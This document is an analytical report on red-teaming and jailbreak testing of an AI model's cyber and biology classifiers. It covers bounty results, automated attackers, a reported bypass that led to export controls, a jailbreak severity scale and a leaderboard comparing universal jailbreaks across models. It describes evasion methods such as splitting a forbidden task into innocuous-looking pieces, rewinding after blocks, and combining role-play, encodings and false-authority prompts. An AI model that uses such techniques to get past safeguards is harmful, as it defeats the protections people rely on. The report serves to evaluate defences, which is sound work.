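The unnamed partner and the UK institute both tried to get answers to single harmful questions past the launch version of the safeguards, with sharply different results. Thirty jailbreaks copied from public sources all failed, which on its own would have led a developer to think the problem was solved, but people who could develop their own jailbreaks found one that worked within hours.

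The institute's jailbreak did not count as universal because it didn't reliably work all the way through a long attack. That standard was reasonable for Anthropic, whose classifiers focus on long tasks, but the same jailbreak might count as universal in a study that scores answers to single questions. The institute was still modifying its attack when Fable 5 went on sale.

The public bounty's 1,000 hours without a universal jailbreak also give only limited reassurance. If such jailbreaks turn up independently at a constant rate, the result is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a rate as high as about one every 330 hours. This bound applies only to attackers like these participants, who had no direct programming access to the model and so couldn't fully automate their attacks. They also couldn't return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block. The model they attacked was Opus 4.8,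 protected by a probe trained for that model.

Anthropic's automated attacker, a version of Claude Opus 4.7 without refusal training, had fewer restrictions and could rewind after a block or divide a task into smaller pieces. It got Opus 4.7 to complete 73% of the tasks and Opus 4.8 to complete 57%, both with their usual safeguards, but got Fable 5 to complete only 5%. This is good evidence that the new safeguards were much stricter against an attacker that adapts, although a classifier with a wide safety margin will block many simple tasks whether or not it is good at recognising attacks.

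In remarks quoted in SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public*, Anthropic described the tasks as mostly simple and unlike real cyber usage. It added that it had seen no successful jailbreaks on complex, realistic tasks in its production system. Trajectory Labs obtained its Firefox exploit from Opus 4.8, so the exploit doesn't contradict this, but it shows that a realistic task could get past very similar safeguards.

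### The Amazon report and the export controls

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the company's account of what happened next:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| June 12 | The US government applies export controls to both, and Anthropic suspends them for all users |
| June 26 | The government approves the return of Mythos 5 for some US organisations |
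| June 30 | The government lifts the controls |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns worldwide with a new classifier |

The government imposed the controls after it learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. The controls required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using the models, inside or outside the United States. Because they took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, it cut off access for all users.

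Anthropic considered the bypass minor. It found that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. It said the technique reached into the safety margin, where it unlocked routine defensive work. It also said that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 by June 30, though expert testing continued.

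The government evidently thought the matter serious enough for emergency controls. Anthropic's account doesn't explain that judgment, but a case can be made for it. The company had released the model to the public relying on its safeguards, and outsiders got past them within three days. If the safeguards failed completely, anyone with an account would have a model that wrote working Firefox exploits ten times as often as its predecessor. Officials couldn't know whether the next bypass would be as harmless as the first.

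Anthropic's comparison with weaker models shows that the outputs in the report gave an attacker almost nothing new. But the technique was tried on easy vulnerabilities, and rerunning those on other models can't show whether it would work on hard ones. Anthropic said the technique exposed none of the model's unique abilities, but published no tests of how far the technique could go.

The word "minor" is also somewhat at odds with Anthropic's own list, which puts exploit writing in the high-risk category that the classifiers should block. By that standard, the classifiers failed by missing the demonstration code, though the failure was probably harmless.

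### Fixing one technique

Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier, which it said blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) also reported Anthropic's figure. Anthropic said that in the remaining cases the model might provide information, but not enough to help an attacker. It acknowledged that the new classifier flagged harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging.

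Anthropic didn't publish the false-positive rates before and after the change, or the number of attempts behind the 99% figure. Without the false-positive rates, outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from recognising the technique and how much from blocking more coding requests in general. Peng and colleagues avoided this problem in their retraining experiments by holding the refusal rate constant.

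The 99% also measures protection against a technique that the developers knew about when they trained the classifier, not against an attacker who studies the new version and changes the technique. Peng and colleagues' retrained guard did much worse against altered versions of an attack than against the original, even though nobody had tailored the alterations to the guard. If Fable 5's classifier behaved similarly, it would still be much harder to beat than before, but the 99% would overstate the gain.

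Anthropic reported that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". It published no results from those tests. The Amazon researchers had already got past the old safeguards, so the Center's researchers can't have meant that the safeguards would stop every bypass.

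The repair took at most 18 days, the length of time the controls were in place. That period also included reviewing Amazon's evidence, government testing and negotiations, so it is a poor measure of how fast Anthropic can retrain a classifier. Attackers couldn't use the bypass during that time because nobody could use the model. A developer can't shut down a widely used product for every reported jailbreak, so it needs a way to decide which ones are urgent.

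### A scale for judging jailbreaks

Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners began drafting such a scale. The version that Anthropic published in July runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), where CJS stands for Cyber Jailbreak Severity. Each level is supposed to be several times as serious as the one below. The score is the sum of four ratings, converted into a level:

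- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have.
- **Breadth:** how many different targets or kinds of attack it works for. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero here.
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little effort and skill somebody who knows the technique needs to turn it into an attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. One that is already public gets the full score.

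If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. Otherwise, reviewers can raise the calculated level, for example if no quick repair is possible, but they can't lower it.

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. The example assumes that no other tool could find the flaw at that time, so the capability gain would have been high if a jailbroken model had found it. A jailbreak that gets a model to find it today scores zero, because every security scanner already detects it and the model's help gives an attacker no advantage.

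By Anthropic's account of the Amazon report, that bypass would also be rated CJS-0, since every model tested could do the same. This scoring is a sensible way to measure the harm of particular outputs but a poor way to measure how badly a safeguard failed. A jailbreak that completely defeated the classifiers would score zero if its discoverer had tried it only on easy vulnerabilities. To prove it was serious, the discoverer would have to get something dangerous out of the model.

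The severity scale measures what an attacker gains from a jailbreak compared with using available tools, including other companies' models. If a rival releases an equally capable model with weak safeguards, a jailbreak of Fable 5 is therefore rated less severe, even though Fable 5's classifiers are no better.

Anthropic promised to start deploying preliminary fixes for the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it had confirmed their severity. It also planned to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock, and opened a programme for researchers to submit cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. Such reports could help Anthropic learn of attacks sooner.

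### Another jailbreak claim and looser rules

A researcher also publicly claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 and shared examples of its supposed output. Eduard Kovacs reports in SecurityWeek that Anthropic examined the examples and concluded that some hadn't come from Fable 5. The others contained general information that was already public. Anthropic also said that a wider review of recent usage had found no sign of anyone getting dangerous material past the safeguards.

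Outsiders can't check that review, because the conversations are private. A review also finds only the attacks its methods can detect, and attacks that got past the classifiers are the most likely to be missed. The researcher's claim was weak too, since an answer containing public information doesn't show that a jailbreak unlocked anything harmful. The exchange therefore provides little evidence for or against the classifiers.

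In August, Anthropic made Fable 5's biology classifier less restrictive. Constantin (2026) reported on August 7, in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, that the company had cut biology blocks by about 85%. The classifier still blocked dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. Anthropic explained in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* that it had started with a very broad classifier so that it could release the model while still refining which requests to block. A large drop in blocks could mean that a classifier has become more precise or just more permissive. Determining which requires testing the old and new versions against the same attackers.

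Fable 5.1 followed on September 1. According to its system card, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin because the new model was better at cyberattacks. But it also allowed everyone to use the model to find vulnerabilities in source code, the human-readable form of a program, which defenders are more likely than attackers to have. The classifiers still block searches for vulnerabilities in compiled programs, a technique more common among attackers. Overall, Anthropic expected fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had produced at launch.

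Amazon's researchers had mostly got Fable 5 to find vulnerabilities. If they were working with source code, then within three months of the suspension Anthropic was openly allowing much of what the new classifier had been trained to block. After such a change, the success rate of attacks can fall even if the classifier has not improved, because some requests no longer count as attacks.

Anthropic also used an improved version of its automated attacker, with an overlapping but larger set of tasks. Fable 5.1 was about as robust as Fable 5. Outside testers had more trouble with it:

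- Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests. It found no universal jailbreak and got no complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone.
- 10a Labs sent over 6,700 prompts and obtained nothing that could serve as a weapon.
- Gray Swan ran an automated attacker on 200 harmful or dual-use questions and got useful answers to two, both dual-use.

Trajectory Labs reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic judged that one was permitted work and that in the other 10 the testers had split a forbidden task into smaller requests, each defensive or educational. In four of those sessions the testers obtained an exploit, but a weaker model did the critical steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models could produce comparable results unaided, but the card includes no test of this.

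Training the classifiers on more examples of forbidden requests would not stop this approach, because the policy allows each piece. The pieces sent to Fable 5.1 did not include the target or the overall goal, and the classifiers blocked requests that stated the goal. Catching the attack would require connecting separate conversations, as the UK institute had recommended after its automated attack on the Constitutional Classifiers.

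Anthropic also changed its summary of the threat. In June, it said nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. In September, it said it had found no evidence of a *critical* jailbreak for Fable 5, Opus 5 or Fable 5.1. The second claim is weaker because Anthropic's example of a critical jailbreak is one that is universal, easy to find and easy to use on a highly capable model. A universal jailbreak that took experts weeks to find might not count as critical.

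### The same attacks on four companies' models

Anthropic designed or commissioned most of these tests. In July 2026, FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, tested Fable 5 alongside its competitors. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly from public papers, code and forums. Typical blocks included role-play, encodings and appeals to false authority. A program combined the blocks at random into 1,000 attacks, and an experienced red-teamer chose another 500 combinations by hand.

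The attacks carried harmful requests in five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. To save money, the researchers first tried each attack on eight requests per area. Attacks that worked on at least half were then tried on 24 new requests, and those that again worked on at least half were tried on the full set of 72. An attack counted as universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of the full set in any one area.

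| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attacks | In 500 expert-chosen attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

The expert's set was half the size, so the raw counts understate what the expert added. The share of attacks that were universal rose from 6.3% to 77% against Grok 4.5 and from 1.8% to 46% against Gemini 3.1 Pro. The expert's attacks did best in the same areas as the random ones, so a developer can use a low-effort random search to find where a guard is weak, but not how weak it is against an experienced attacker.

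The $14,000 figure comes from *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's summary of the results. It is a statistical lower limit, not a price at which the safeguards fail, and it depends on how many attacks the researchers tried. They found no universal jailbreak in 1,000 random attacks, which means, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 0.3% of such attacks would work. The building blocks can be combined in more than 100 million valid ways, so 0.3% would be more than 300,000 universal jailbreaks. All the costs assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software.

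The automated graders probably missed some successes. Compared with human judgments, they missed 23.6% of real jailbreaks and wrongly counted 2.3% of failures as successes. If those errors were spread evenly across requests, an attack that worked on 90% of them would score about 69% and wouldn't count as universal. Such errors could hide a few jailbreaks of the stronger models, but they can't explain the gap between zero and several hundred.

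Timm and colleagues deliberately excluded attacks that adapt to the target, so their 1,500 attacks are a large and varied but static test set. They found no universal jailbreak for either Fable 5 or Opus 4.8, so their test couldn't distinguish the two. Anthropic's automated attacker, which did adapt, got Opus 4.8 to complete 57% of its tasks and Fable 5 to complete 5%. The tasks were different, and Opus 4.8's safeguards permit more cyber work, but safeguards that show no universal jailbreak in a static test can evidently still do badly against an adaptive attacker.

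Three other details limit the comparison with Anthropic's tests. FAR.AI sent ordinary chat messages, while Fable 5's cyber classifiers focus on long tasks that the model carries out as an agent. The researchers attacked Fable 5 in the week of July 13, before Anthropic relaxed its biology classifier, so their biology result applies to the earlier, broader classifier. They also tested each company's whole system, including the model's own training to refuse, so the results can't show how much of the protection came from classifiers, let alone from synthetic training data.

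Timm and colleagues attribute the strongest results to more than a year of work on layered defences at Anthropic and OpenAI. Such progress can be uneven across areas. Expert-chosen attacks included 10 universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but in the other four areas Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3 or more.

An attacker who wants help with a weapon can choose the least protected model that is capable enough. Fable 5's classifiers may therefore do more to keep Anthropic's model out of an attack than to prevent the attack. They matter most for tasks that Fable 5 can do and less protected models can't, which in June 2026 probably included writing difficult exploits.

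### From minutes to hours, and perhaps days

The UK AI Security Institute reported in 2025 that the time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to hours. Its newer figures, from testing Fable 5, measure something slightly different. Testers took a few hours to find a jailbreak for single cyber questions, and about two more days to extend it to some steps of longer attacks. They couldn't reliably complete whole attacks in the time they had.

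The institute warned against treating those times as a measure of Fable 5's relative robustness. The testing period was short, and the testers had to adapt their methods to long agentic tasks, which they had not attacked in this way before. Some of the extra days may therefore reflect the unfamiliar setting rather than better classifiers. The testers could be faster on a second attempt now that they have the methods.

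Other testers' times suggest the same. Trajectory Labs had already developed its Firefox strategy against an earlier version of the safeguards and still needed five days to adapt it. It spent roughly another five days on Boundary Point Jailbreaking, the automated method that had beaten the Constitutional Classifiers, and got some answers to single questions but no universal jailbreak. Anthropic expected the classifiers to withstand "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts", so a universal jailbreak after a week or two of expert work would be consistent with its forecast.
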